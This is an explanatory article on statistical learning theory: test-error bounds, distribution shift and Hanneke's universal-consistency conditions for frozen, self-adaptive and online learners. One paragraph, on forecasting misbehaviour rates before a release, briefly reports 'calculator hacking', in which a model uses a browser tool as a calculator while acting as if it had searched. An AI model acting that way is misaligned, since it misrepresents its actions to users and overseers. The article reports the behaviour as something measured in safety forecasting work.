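# Can pre-deployment tests bound a deployed model's error rate when its traffic changes over time?

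## What a test before release measures, and what changes afterwards

Developers of a machine-learning model usually test it before release by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and reporting the share it gets wrong. Users care about the share it will get wrong on the inputs they send over the following months or years. A standard statistical method for inferring the second number from the first assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, in the same proportions and with the same correct answers. This assumption often fails, for example when spammers rewrite their messages or people find new uses for a chatbot.

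When inputs change in this way, a test result alone does not bound the later error rate. A bound also needs either an assumption about how much the future can differ from the past, or data from after release, preferably with correct answers. Learnability theory is a branch of mathematics about which streams of data permit learning at all. Its theorems describe what a learning method achieves in the limit, as its training data grow without end, so they do not provide such a bound for a single finished model that passed a finite test.

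### Test error, deployed error rate and long-run error rate

The *data process* of a model is the whole random sequence of inputs X1, X2, ... that reach it. The inputs may depend on one another, and their probabilities may change over time. *Traffic* is the part of the process that arrives after release. A *fixed model* is one that its developers settle before the test and then leave alone, so that it treats a given input the same way in the test and a year later. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random still qualifies, if the odds stay the same.)

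The model's *test error* is its share of mistakes on labelled data (inputs with known correct answers) collected before release. Its *deployed error rate* is its share of mistakes on the traffic it receives over a stated period, such as the first month or the first million requests. The period matters because the rate can change from month to month.

Theorists often let the period grow for ever instead of picking one, and look at the running average, which is mistakes so far divided by inputs so far. If the inputs are independent and all follow the same distribution, the running average settles at the probability of a mistake on a single input. With changing traffic it may never settle. For example, inputs might arrive in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the model alternating between blocks where it gets every input right and blocks where it gets every input wrong. Each block is larger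 than all the earlier ones combined, so the running average swings for ever between about one third and about two thirds. For this reason Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, uses the limit superior, roughly the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. It always exists, and in the example it is two thirds. No finite stretch of traffic affects the *long-run error rate* in this sense, so a model could get its first billion inputs wrong and still have a long-run error rate of zero.

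### The bound for traffic that does not change

Take a classifier that makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test cases, a test error of 2%, and suppose that the test cases and all future cases come independently from one distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a bound for k mistakes in n test cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error probability ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

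For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.012, so the error probability is at most about 3.2%. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test sample, meaning that at most one sample in twenty would give a bound that is too low. Langford prefers an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which lowers the bound to about 2.25%, but the looser formula makes it easier to see where each assumption enters.

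The square-root term comes from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. Each test case scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and p1, ..., pn are the probabilities of a mistake on the n cases. The average score is the test error, and its expected value is the average of the p's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the test error falls below its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the bound from the expected value of exp(λ × gap), where the gap is the expected test error minus the actual test error and λ is any positive number. Because the cases are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, that expected value is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity seldom exceeds a large multiple of its average, then limits the probability of a large gap, and choosing the best λ gives the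 square-root term.

The argument so far does not assume that the test cases are identically distributed. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* requires only independence and bounded values, and Binghamton University's *Concentration Inequalities* explicitly covers variables with different distributions. So the 3.2% is a bound on (p1 + ... + pn)/n, the model's error probability averaged over the test occasions. The last step assumes identical distributions, which makes all the p's equal to one number p and makes p the probability of a mistake on every future case as well. Without that assumption, the 3.2% still holds for the conditions under which the developers collected the test data, but it does not bound the error rate next month.

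The deployed error rate is the share of requests the classifier actually gets wrong. This share can differ from the error probability p, so its bound needs a small extra allowance. Under the same assumptions, the share over a million requests exceeds p by more than 0.12 percentage points with probability at most 5%. A change in traffic can raise the error rate by much more. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of ordinary inputs and on 21% of an unusual kind, which makes up 5% of the test. Its error probability is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. If the unusual kind grows to 30% of traffic, the error probability rises to 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 21% = 7%, more than double the bound, although the test was sound and the model has not changed.

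Langford says the only unverifiable assumption in his framework is that the data are drawn independently from one distribution. In his example of forecasting rain, independence is a reasonable approximation only if the sampled days are far apart. The bound also requires developers to choose the model without seeing the test cases. Gorriz warns that measuring error on the data used to fit the model gives too low an estimate.

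Developers of large language models face the same problem when they forecast rates of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt at OpenAI to make test inputs as similar to future traffic as old data allow. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the production environment. They estimate that their largest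 error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

In that release, changed traffic hurt the forecasts less than a flawed simulation did. Williams and colleagues still describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, which they say can change with such things as new applications, world events, new tools and the season. Rates also changed during the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) complicate that comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain of a test as part of the claim. For example, a company that has tested a self-driving system in certain places, weather and traffic has evidence about those conditions, and needs more evidence for any others.

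### Covariate shift and concept drift

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. In winter it receives pictures of rain and snow, but what counts as a car has not changed. In *concept drift*, the correct answer to a given input changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of fashion, where the same photograph of a coat may deserve the label "fashionable" one year and not the next. In symbols, with x for the input and y for the correct answer, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), while concept drift changes P(y | x).

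Researchers have used these names loosely. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one that defines it as a change in P(y | x). They defined a separate class for cases in which both P(x) and P(y | x) change, which they thought were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Real traffic can change in more than one way at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example from medicine, where a flu season changes how many patients have a disease, and mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

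Someone who sees the inputs but not the correct answers may be able to detect covariate shift, because it changes the inputs, but can miss concept drift, which may leave them unchanged. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The pictures would not change, so nobody could detect the switch by looking at them, but a previously perfect classifier would then always be wrong. The same problem affects the statistical certificates studied in *Available Guardrails* (2026), for models that answer only when they are sufficiently sure. These certificates hold only for the distribution that the certification data came from. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, comparing old and new inputs does not show how to correct the certificates.

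A shift is not always harmful, though. Podkopaev and Ramdas show simulated data in which the inputs shift noticeably, but a classifier that separated the classes well before the shift still does so afterwards. If the unusual inputs in the example above had become rarer after release, the error rate would have fallen.

### Stationary, ergodic and non-stationary processes

Stationarity and ergodicity describe a whole stream of inputs, whereas covariate shift and concept drift describe the difference between two moments. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, explains informally that a process is *stationary* if the time index carries no information. Inputs 1 to 100 then follow the same probabilities as inputs 1,001 to 1,100. A process is *ergodic* if the frequency of every event that spans finitely many steps settles at a constant that is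 the same in every run. Independent draws from one distribution have both properties. A process can also be stationary without being ergodic. For example, one coin toss might decide whether a diagnostic model permanently serves a children's hospital or a geriatric ward. Judged before the toss, every day has the same probabilities, but the long-run frequencies depend on how the coin falls.

Even together, stationarity and ergodicity do not make the 3.2% a reliable estimate of the long-run error rate because, as Ryabko stresses, they do not guarantee how fast the frequencies settle. For example, traffic might switch at random between two regimes, on average once in a million inputs, and a model might err on 2% of inputs in one regime and 20% in the other. If the starting regime is also random, this process is stationary and ergodic, and the long-run error rate is 11%. But a test on 10,000 consecutive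 inputs will nearly always fall inside a single regime and show an error rate of about 2% or 20%.

A *non-stationary* process is one whose probabilities change over time, whether mildly or drastically. Demand for Santa hats at a shop, another example from Dive into Deep Learning, rises and falls with the calendar, and over many years its frequencies may well settle. Spammers write new messages because filters catch the old ones, so their messages may never return to an earlier pattern.

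### Universal consistency and access after release

Learnability theory studies learners, which are procedures that turn n labelled examples into a model. Hanneke assumes an unknown *target function*, a rule that gives every input its correct answer and never changes. A learner is *universally consistent* under a data process if, for every target function, its long-run error rate goes to zero with probability one as n grows. The inputs may change over time, but the fixed target function excludes concept drift and noise in the answers.

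What a learner can achieve depends on the information it receives after training. In *inductive* learning, the model stays frozen. In *self-adaptive* learning, it may update on the new inputs, without their answers. In *online* learning, it also receives the correct answer after each prediction, as a weather forecaster does the next day. Hanneke notes that online learning needs someone to keep supplying those answers. For frozen and self-adaptive learners, whether universal consistency is possible depends only on Condition 1, a requirement on how often inputs land in ever smaller regions. Hanneke also argues that universal consistency has to be assumed possible for a given process, because no statistical test can reliably tell whether it is, even as the test's data grow without limit.

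Evaluators can have any of the same three levels of access, and theirs need not match the model's. A company may keep a model frozen and still pay experts to label a sample of its traffic every week. Evaluators who see nothing after release have only the test error and any assumptions they make, such as a limit on how fast the distribution can drift. Those who see unlabelled inputs can measure how the mix has changed. In the example of the unusual inputs, they would see the share rise from 5% to 30% and could calculate the new error rate of 7% from the old test results, if the error rate within each kind had stayed the same. They cannot confirm that condition from the inputs alone. Evaluators who have the correct answers can count mistakes directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such counts to track the "running risk", the average error probability over all cases so far, where each case may have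 its own distribution. Because the answers arrive after the predictions, the count covers only traffic that the model has already served.

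## Theorems on models that get no correct answers after release

Many deployed models, whether frozen or self-adaptive, never receive the correct answers to the inputs they handle. Learning theorists have asked which data processes still allow the long-run error rate to go to zero as the training data grow. In 2017 Hanneke gave an exact condition for the case where each input has one unchanging correct answer. Earlier work had mostly allowed noisy answers, where the same input can have different correct answers at different times, but had assumed more about the inputs.

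### Consistency results before 2017

With noisy answers, even the best possible model makes mistakes. For example, two patients with identical records can have different diseases. The usual goal is therefore to approach the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any model could have. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, showed how to do this with independent data from one distribution. He studied learners that predict the answer for a new input by taking a weighted average of the answers in the training data. He worked out which weights make such a learner consistent, and constructed suitable ones from the new input's nearest neighbours. The result holds for any distribution, so a developer can choose the weights without knowing the distribution.

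Other statisticians dropped the assumption of independence. Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric Inference for Ergodic, Stationary Time Series*, estimated the probabilities of the next value in a stationary ergodic series from a finite stretch of its past. Their estimates converge to the true probabilities given the infinite past. *Strongly consistent nonparametric forecasting and regression for stationary ergodic sequences* (2007) presents a method for estimating the average answer to a given input from such data. The method works if the user knows a limit on how steeply that average can change between nearby inputs, and it does not need a *mixing* assumption, which would require distant parts of the series to be nearly independent. Without that assumption, according to the same paper, nobody can guarantee how fast the estimates converge.

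Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proved that some such restriction is unavoidable. No procedure is consistent for every stationary ergodic process of inputs and answers, even if all the inputs and answers lie between 0 and 1. The same is true of classification with only two possible answers. Nobel's theorem applies to procedures that learn from a finite set of labelled examples. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022) lists several earlier works with universally consistent learners for all stationary ergodic processes. Those results are compatible with Nobel's because the learners are online and receive the correct answer after every prediction.

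Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007), in *Learning from dependent observations*, also dropped stationarity. They assumed only a law of large numbers, meaning that the share of cases of any given kind settles at a constant. These constants define a limiting probability distribution, P. For a fixed model with a bounded loss, the average loss then converges to the expected loss under P, no matter when counting starts. So if the test and deployment cases come from the same such process, a long enough test and a long enough deployment will give nearly the same error rate, even if the probabilities change along the way.

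The difficulty is knowing what counts as long enough. Steinwart and colleagues studied support vector machines, which balance fit to the training data against a penalty for complicated models. They proved that for every process with a law of large numbers, some schedule for reducing the penalty makes the machine consistent. But the right schedule depends on the process, and Nobel's theorem implies that no single schedule, and no method of choosing one from the data, works for all of them. Steinwart and colleagues trace this to the lack of a common speed of convergence. For each process, the chance of a large gap between the average over n cases and its limit goes to zero as n grows, but no single bound on that chance covers every process. If the process also satisfies a suitable mixing assumption, developers can fix the schedule in advance, even for some non-stationary processes.

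### The optimist's reasoning

Hanneke objects that theorists chose assumptions such as independence and stationarity mainly because they make proofs easier. He starts instead from what he calls an optimist's decision theory. Anyone who pursues a goal has already assumed that it is achievable, so a strategy may rely on that assumption, and ideally on nothing else. Such a strategy succeeds wherever any strategy could, so if it fails, no other strategy would have succeeded.

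In learning, the goal is universal consistency. A learning rule is *optimistically universal* if it is universally consistent under every data process for which some rule is universally consistent. This requirement is demanding because each process might have its own successful rule even if no single rule succeeds under all of them.

In the formal version, a loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the answer that the target function f* gives. For classification the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. Let f_n be the frozen model that a learner produces from n labelled examples. Its long-run loss is

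L(f_n) = limsup as t → ∞ of (1/t) × [ ℓ(f_n(X_{n+1}), f*(X_{n+1})) + ... + ℓ(f_n(X_{n+t}), f*(X_{n+t})) ].

For a self-adaptive learner, the model may differ from step to step, but the formula is otherwise the same.

The first limit holds n fixed while t grows, which gives the long-run loss of one model. The second lets n grow, which gives the long-run losses of a sequence of models trained on more and more data. Universal consistency concerns only the limit of these losses, so any single model may still have a high long-run error rate.

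### Condition 1

For a region A of the input space, let μ(A) be the long-run frequency of visits to A, again defined with a limit superior:

μ(A) = limsup as T → ∞ of (number of inputs among X_1, ..., X_T that fall in A) / T.

Let A_1, A_2, ... be a sequence of regions, each contained in the one before, such that no input belongs to all of them. A process satisfies *Condition 1* if, for every such sequence, the expected value of μ(A_k) goes to zero as k grows.

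Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and A_k contains every number from k upwards. No number belongs to every A_k. If the traffic is 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, all but finitely many inputs fall in any given A_k, so every A_k has long-run frequency 1 and Condition 1 fails.

Traffic can satisfy the condition even if every input is new. Independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 practically never repeat, but they satisfy it because a region's frequency equals its length, and the lengths of the shrinking regions go to zero. Traffic can also violate the condition even if every old input returns. For example, traffic could arrive in blocks that each repeat a single number, in the order 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; and so on, with each block vastly longer than all the earlier ones together. Every number then returns infinitely often and has a long-run frequency of 1. But however much data a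 model has trained on, it will later meet a number it has never seen, in a block long enough to dominate the running average.

Hanneke also describes Condition 1 in terms of measure theory. A probability distribution is additive, which means that the probability of two separate regions combined is the sum of their probabilities. Long-run frequencies need not be additive. If two kinds of input take turns making up most of the traffic, each can have a long-run frequency of two thirds, and these sum to more than one. But the frequency of a combined region is at most the sum of the separate frequencies, a larger region has at least the frequency of any region inside it, and the empty region has frequency zero. A function with these properties is a *submeasure*, and it is *continuous* if its value also goes to zero along every sequence of regions that shrinks to nothing. Condition 1 holds exactly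 when the expected long-run frequency is a continuous submeasure.

Condition 1 is also equivalent to a requirement that, roughly, unfamiliar kinds of input become rare as inputs accumulate. More precisely, for every division of the input space into separate regions, possibly infinitely many, the combined long-run frequency of visits to the regions that the first n inputs missed must go to zero as n grows, with probability one. Under Condition 1, the same holds for regions that the first n inputs visited fewer than any fixed number of times.

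All stationary processes satisfy Condition 1, and so do all processes with convergent relative frequencies, meaning that the frequency of every region settles to a limit. The expected values of these limits form an ordinary probability distribution, which is always continuous in the sense above. Some processes whose frequencies never settle also satisfy the condition.

Hanneke's central result, Theorem 7, is that the following three statements are equivalent for any data process:

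- The process satisfies Condition 1.
- Some inductive learner is universally consistent under the process.
- Some self-adaptive learner is universally consistent under the process.

Seeing unlabelled traffic therefore does not make any more processes learnable. The condition also does not involve the answers, so it is the same for a spam filter with two possible answers and a classifier with a thousand. Online learners can succeed under more processes. Hanneke proves that a weaker requirement, Condition 2, is necessary for online learning.

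### Why no learner succeeds without Condition 1

If Condition 1 fails, then the input space can be divided into regions such that, with positive probability, the long-run frequency of visits to regions that the first n inputs missed stays above some positive level, however large n is.

Suppose the target function is random, with a coin toss for each region deciding whether the correct answer for all inputs in it is "yes" or "no". The training data show the results of the tosses for the regions containing the first n inputs, but give no information about the other regions, because the tosses are independent. Later unlabelled inputs do not help either, since the tosses do not affect which inputs arrive. Any learner therefore has a 50% chance of being wrong on each input from a region missing from the training data.

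If 10% of traffic always falls in such regions, the learner's long-run error rate, averaged over all the coin tosses, is at least 5% no matter how much it trains. At least one set of tosses must give an error rate as high as the average, and that set defines a fixed target function on which the learner fails. This holds for every learner, so none is universally consistent. For other bounded losses, Hanneke replaces the 50% error rate in these regions with half the distance between the two possible answers, since no prediction can be close to both.

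The proof depends on allowing every possible target. Real tasks usually have more structure than a separate coin toss for each region. For example, a filter may recognise a new kind of spam that shares links or phrases with older kinds. So good predictions on a particular task can still be possible when a process violates Condition 1, but no learner can work for all targets without assuming such structure.

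### A process that defeats the nearest-neighbour rule

Condition 1 guarantees that some learner succeeds, but many familiar learners can still fail. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the answer of the closest training input. It is universally consistent when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and the target is fixed and noiseless. However, Hanneke constructs a process on the numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfies Condition 1 and makes the rule fail badly.

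The process runs in epochs. In each one, most inputs fall at random in one half of the interval, and the rest form an evenly spaced grid in the other half. The halves swap roles after each epoch. In epoch k, one input in every k belongs to the grid. The correct answer is "yes" for grid points and "no" for all other inputs. The process starts with a single input at 0, which counts as a grid point. The first epochs after that are as follows.

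| Epoch | Random inputs (answer "no") | Grid inputs (answer "yes") |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in the lower half | 1 in the upper half |
| 3 | 18 in the upper half | 9 in the lower half |
| 4 | 2,700 in the lower half | 900 in the upper half |
| 5 | 52,707,600 in the upper half | 13,176,900 in the lower half |

A nearest-neighbour model trained on everything up to the end of epoch 5 has about 13 million grid points in the lower half with the answer "yes" and only 2,701 random points there with the answer "no". It therefore predicts "yes" on more than 99.9% of the lower half. It predicts "no" almost everywhere in the upper half. A test on 10,000 random inputs held out from epoch 5 would have had an expected error well below 0.1%.

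In epoch 6 the halves swap. Five in six inputs fall at random in the lower half, where the correct answer is "no" and the model nearly always predicts "yes". The rest are grid points in the upper half, where the model is also nearly always wrong. Epoch 6 is so much longer than all the earlier epochs combined that the running average of mistakes rises close to 100%. In epoch 7 the model is right again almost every time, and the average falls back towards zero. The average keeps swinging like this forever, so the long-run error rate is close to 100%. Training for more epochs does not help, because the models frozen at the end of later odd-numbered epochs fail in the same way.

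The process satisfies Condition 1 because grid points make up an ever smaller share of the traffic, one in k, and the rest spread evenly over one half or the other. A region of length s therefore has a long-run frequency of at most 2s, which goes to zero as the region shrinks. The model fails because grid points are rare over the whole process but crowd one half of the interval when training stops. According to Hanneke, similar constructions defeat most learning methods in common use, including support vector machines with a popular type of kernel.

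### How a learner can succeed under Condition 1

Hanneke's remedy is to judge candidate models by their average error up to earlier moments as well as over the complete training set. In the example above, a learner at the end of epoch 5 might compare two candidates. The constant model always answers "no", and the split model answers "yes" in the lower half and "no" in the upper half. Over all the training data, the split model is almost perfect and the constant model is wrong on about 20% of inputs. But at the end of epoch 4, the split model would have been wrong on about 99% of the inputs up to then, and the constant model on about 25%. A learner that compares each model's highest running average error since the end of epoch 4 therefore picks the constant model. This is the right choice because the constant model errs only on grid points and has a long-run error rate of zero.

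In general, the learner has a finite list of candidate models and picks the one with the smallest value of

the maximum, over m from m_n to n, of the average loss on the first m training examples,

give or take a small tolerance. The starting point m_n grows with n, so that very early fluctuations stop counting, and the list of candidates grows as well.

For this to work, the lists must eventually contain a good approximation to any target. When the inputs are vectors of real numbers, Hanneke builds regions from finitely many balls with rational centres and radii, and models that give a constant answer on each region. There are countably many such models, so he can put them in a single sequence and use longer and longer initial parts of it as the lists. Finitely many balls may not match a target's regions exactly, but the mismatch shrinks as the approximation improves, and by Condition 1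 the long-run frequency of inputs that fall in it goes to zero. Condition 1 is also equivalent to the existence of such lists.

The learner must also estimate long-run losses from finite data. For any fixed finite list of candidates, the maximum of each candidate's running averages from m_n to n approaches its long-run loss if m_n grows slowly enough. How slowly it must grow depends on the process. If the traffic changes only once in a billion inputs, the learner needs data from several changes before its estimates for a long list of candidates are reliable. The frozen learner in the proof of Theorem 7 therefore uses a schedule tuned to one process, much like the penalty schedule of Steinwart and colleagues.

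### What unlabelled traffic adds

A self-adaptive learner can use the traffic to adjust the schedule. Without correct answers, it cannot measure how often a candidate is wrong after release, but it can measure how often two candidates disagree. Hanneke's rule calculates the running average of this disagreement for every pair of models on a list. It then compares the highest average so far with the highest average during training, leaving out the earliest inputs in both cases. The list is acceptable if the increase is small for every pair. The rule takes the longest acceptable list and picks a model from it by applying the method of worst running averages to the original labelled examples.

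Suppose a candidate did well in training but would do badly on later traffic. If the list is long enough, it also contains a model that stays close to the target throughout. The two models agreed on nearly all the training inputs but disagree more often after release. This increase in disagreement makes the list unacceptable, so the rule falls back on a shorter one.

As traffic accumulates, the highest level of disagreement never falls, so the list never grows. Its length cannot drop below one, so after some finite time the length stops changing, and so does the model. Mistakes before that time don't affect the long-run average, but the proof gives no limit on how long that takes. Hanneke proves that this one rule is universally consistent under every process that satisfies Condition 1, so an optimistically universal self-adaptive rule exists (his Theorem 5).

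### Why no frozen learner is optimistically universal

No inductive rule has this property if the inputs form an uncountable *Polish space*, such as the real numbers or vectors of real numbers (Theorem 6). For any inductive rule, Hanneke constructs a process that satisfies Condition 1 but under which the rule is not universally consistent. His proof adapts ideas from Nobel's.

The process again runs in stages. In stage k, one input in k comes from a region R_k, where the answer is "yes", and the others come from outside it, where the answer is "no". The region covers half of the space in alternating stripes, which become finer from stage to stage. The labelled data fit two explanations equally well. Either "yes" is correct throughout R_k, or the few "yes" answers are isolated exceptions in a space where the answer is otherwise "no".

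The stage continues until the learner is very likely to produce a model that answers "yes" on more than a quarter of the space. If that never happens, the traffic never changes, and "yes" is the correct answer throughout R_k except at scattered individual points. With positive probability, the learner then keeps producing models that are wrong on at least half of R_k, and therefore on at least one input in 2k over the long run.

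If such a model does become likely after n inputs, the traffic changes so that, until input number n², inputs come from the entire space and the correct answer is "no". The model frozen at time n is wrong on more than a quarter of these inputs. The next stage then begins, and it ends with a similar run of inputs. These runs are so long compared with what came before them that the frozen model's long-run error rate stays at about a quarter or more.

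A self-adaptive learner avoids this failure because it receives the unlabelled inputs. During training, the models "yes on R_k" and "always no" disagree on one input in k. When inputs from R_k become more common after release, the models disagree on about half of the inputs, and the rule above responds to that increase.

Hanneke designed the process so that its relative frequencies converge, which gives a stronger result, Corollary 30. If one of the stages never ends, the mix of inputs stays constant from then on, so the frequencies converge. If every stage ends, the share of inputs from the special regions goes to zero, and the stripes become so fine that leaving out the stripes hardly changes how often the traffic visits any other region. The inputs are also independent. So no single method of training a frozen model is universally consistent under every such process, even when the inputs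 are independent and their frequencies converge. Stone's setting also assumes that all inputs follow the same distribution.

The result is different for a countable input space, such as the set of all finite texts. There, memorising the training data and guessing on everything else is an optimistically universal inductive rule. A model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs. Every data process then satisfies Condition 1, because a sequence of regions that shrinks to nothing must become empty after finitely many steps. Strictly speaking, Theorem 6 therefore does not apply to a language model. But the positive result has little practical use, because memorisation works only once nearly all traffic consists of exact repetitions. For long texts, that would take far more data than anyone could collect.

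### Noise, unbounded losses and speed

Hanneke assumes a fixed target function, so his theorems do not cover concept drift or noisy answers. His self-adaptive rule is universally consistent under every stationary input process when the answers are noiseless, but Nobel showed that with noisy answers, no procedure given a finite set of labelled examples can be consistent under all stationary ergodic processes.

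The theorems above also require a bounded loss. An error rate qualifies because each mistake counts as at most 1, but the financial cost of underestimating a flood may have no limit. According to *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022), universal learning with unbounded losses is possible only if the process visits finitely many different inputs, which rules out even independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

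Universal consistency comes with no rate of convergence, which is the most serious limitation for predicting an actual model's error rate. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) notes that in most situations no uniform rate is possible, even for independent data from one distribution. The number of examples a learner needs to bring its error rate below 1% depends on the target function and the data process, and it can be arbitrarily large. Even if a developer knew that the traffic satisfied Condition 1, they could not calculate from these theorems whether a billion training examples were enough to reach a given error rate.

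## Theorems on models that keep receiving correct answers

An online learner receives the correct answer after each prediction, so it can correct itself before the same kind of input returns. This lets it succeed under some processes where every frozen and self-adaptive learner fails. Hanneke counts an online learner's mistakes from the first input, with no separate training period, and universal consistency requires the running average of these mistakes to go to zero. Because an online learner keeps changing, a test before release measures only the version that existed at the time.

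### Condition 2

Divide the input space into separate regions, possibly infinitely many. A process satisfies *Condition 2* if, for every such division,

(number of different regions that X_1, ..., X_T fall in) / T → 0 as T → ∞,

with probability one. Each region is new only once, so the number of regions visited equals the number of inputs that were the first in their region. Under Condition 2, inputs of a new kind therefore make up a shrinking share of all inputs, however one defines the kinds.

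Hanneke proves that online learning needs this condition by reusing the argument in which an independent coin toss decides the correct answer for each region. An online learner receives the answer after the first visit to a region, so it has to guess only on that visit. If the share of first visits does not go to zero, these guesses alone keep the long-run error rate above zero for some target function. A frozen model can be wrong on every visit to a region that its training data missed, so it needs the stricter Condition 1.

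Hanneke uses an example to show that the two conditions differ. A new input point takes over each time the elapsed time doubles. Point z1 arrives at step 1, z2 at steps 2 and 3, z3 at steps 4 to 7, z4 at steps 8 to 15, and so on. Point z21 first arrives at step 1,048,576 (2^20). A learner that memorises every answer can be wrong only when a point is new, so by then it has made at most 21 mistakes, an error rate of 0.002%. The inputs fall in at most as many regions as there are distinct points, so Condition 2 holds.

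A model frozen one step earlier has received the correct answers for 20 points, none of which appears again. For some target functions, it is wrong on every later input. Unlabelled inputs would not help, because the arrival of z21 gives no information about its correct answer. Condition 1 fails here, as it does for the traffic 1, 2, 3 and so on, because every point eventually stops appearing.

Every process that satisfies Condition 1 also allows universally consistent online learning. Hanneke proves this with a learner that combines many copies of his self-adaptive rule. Copy i uses the first i correct answers and only unlabelled inputs after that, and the learner gives more weight to copies that have made fewer mistakes.

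When the input space is countable, Condition 2 is both necessary and sufficient. In that case, it means that the number of distinct inputs grows more slowly than the total number of inputs, and memorisation is an optimistically universal online rule.

Hanneke proves that no statistical test can reliably tell whether a process allows online learning by constructing, for any proposed test, a process that alternates between two kinds of phase. In one kind, a single input repeats until the test is more likely than not to return "learnable". In the other, every input is new until the test is more likely than not to return "not learnable". If some phase never ends, the test never becomes more than 50% likely to be right, and if every phase ends, its verdict never settles. The same argument works for frozen and self-adaptive learning.

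### A nearest-neighbour rule with a cap

Hanneke left two questions open for uncountable spaces such as the real numbers. He offered $1,000 for determining whether Condition 2 is sufficient there, and $5,000 for determining whether an optimistically universal online rule exists. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that both answers are yes for bounded losses. His optimistically universal rule is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule.

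Blanchard constructs a process on which the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule fails. The process produces numbers between 0 and 1 in blocks. Each block begins with a random fraction whose denominator is a power of two, such as 5/16, for which the correct answer is "yes". The other numbers in the block approach the fraction, each four times closer than the one before, and their correct answer is "no". The fraction is the nearest earlier number to each of them, so the rule wrongly answers "yes" every time. The blocks slowly grow longer, and the error rate approaches 100%.

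This process is otherwise easy to learn. A model that always answers "no" has a long-run error rate of zero, and even Condition 1 holds, because the share of inputs in any region converges to the region's length. Blanchard adapts the process so that a majority vote among several neighbours also fails if the number of neighbours used after n inputs is small compared with n / (log n)^(1+δ), for some δ above zero.

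The trouble is that a single stored point can mislead any number of later predictions. Blanchard's rule uses each stored point as a neighbour at most twice:

1. If the input has occurred before, the rule gives the remembered answer.
2. Otherwise, it gives the answer of the nearest stored point.
3. It then stores the new input with its correct answer, and removes the neighbour from the store if this was the neighbour's second use.

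In the process above, the fraction at the start of a block causes mistakes on the next two inputs, and the rule then removes it. For every later input in the block, the nearest stored point is the previous input, whose answer is "no", so the prediction is correct. From some block onwards, the rule therefore makes at most three mistakes per block, counting a possible mistake on the fraction itself. Since the blocks keep growing, the error rate goes to zero.

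Any cap of two or more works. With a cap of one, each new input would replace the only stored point, so the rule would repeat the answer to the latest new input.

The cap also removes useful points, so Blanchard has to show that it does no lasting harm. He starts with a cap of four and the target "is the input at most ½?". The rule can then make a mistake only if the nearest stored point lies on the other side of ½, which requires the new input to be closer to ½ than to any stored point on its own side. The rule removes a stored point only after four new inputs have used it, and in enough cases at least three of these lie on the same side and replace it. The mistakes must therefore get ever closer to ½.

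Blanchard divides the line into intervals that become narrower towards ½. If mistakes made up a fixed share of the inputs, a fixed share of the inputs would be the first in their interval, which Condition 2 rules out. He then shows that if the rule succeeds for certain sets of inputs, it also succeeds for their complements and unions. Since the rule succeeds for intervals, it therefore succeeds for every measurable target.

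Blanchard's theorem guarantees no rate of convergence. For example, the number of different inputs could grow like T / ln ln T. This is slower than T, so Condition 2 can hold, but about a third of the first billion inputs would be new when they arrived.

### When only some target functions are possible

Universal consistency covers every target function, but developers often know something about the target. If they can narrow it to a short list of functions, an online learner can have a fixed limit on its mistakes without any assumption about the traffic. With a list of 1,000 functions, for example, the learner can always predict the answer given by most of the functions that fit every correct answer so far. Each mistake then rules out at least half of the remaining functions, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long it runs. This limit holds only if one of the 1,000 functions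 is exactly right.

*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) studies infinite *concept classes*, which are sets of possible target functions with yes-or-no answers. Hanneke and Wang require that, at any given time, some function in the class fits all the answers so far. Their theorems depend on two kinds of tree.

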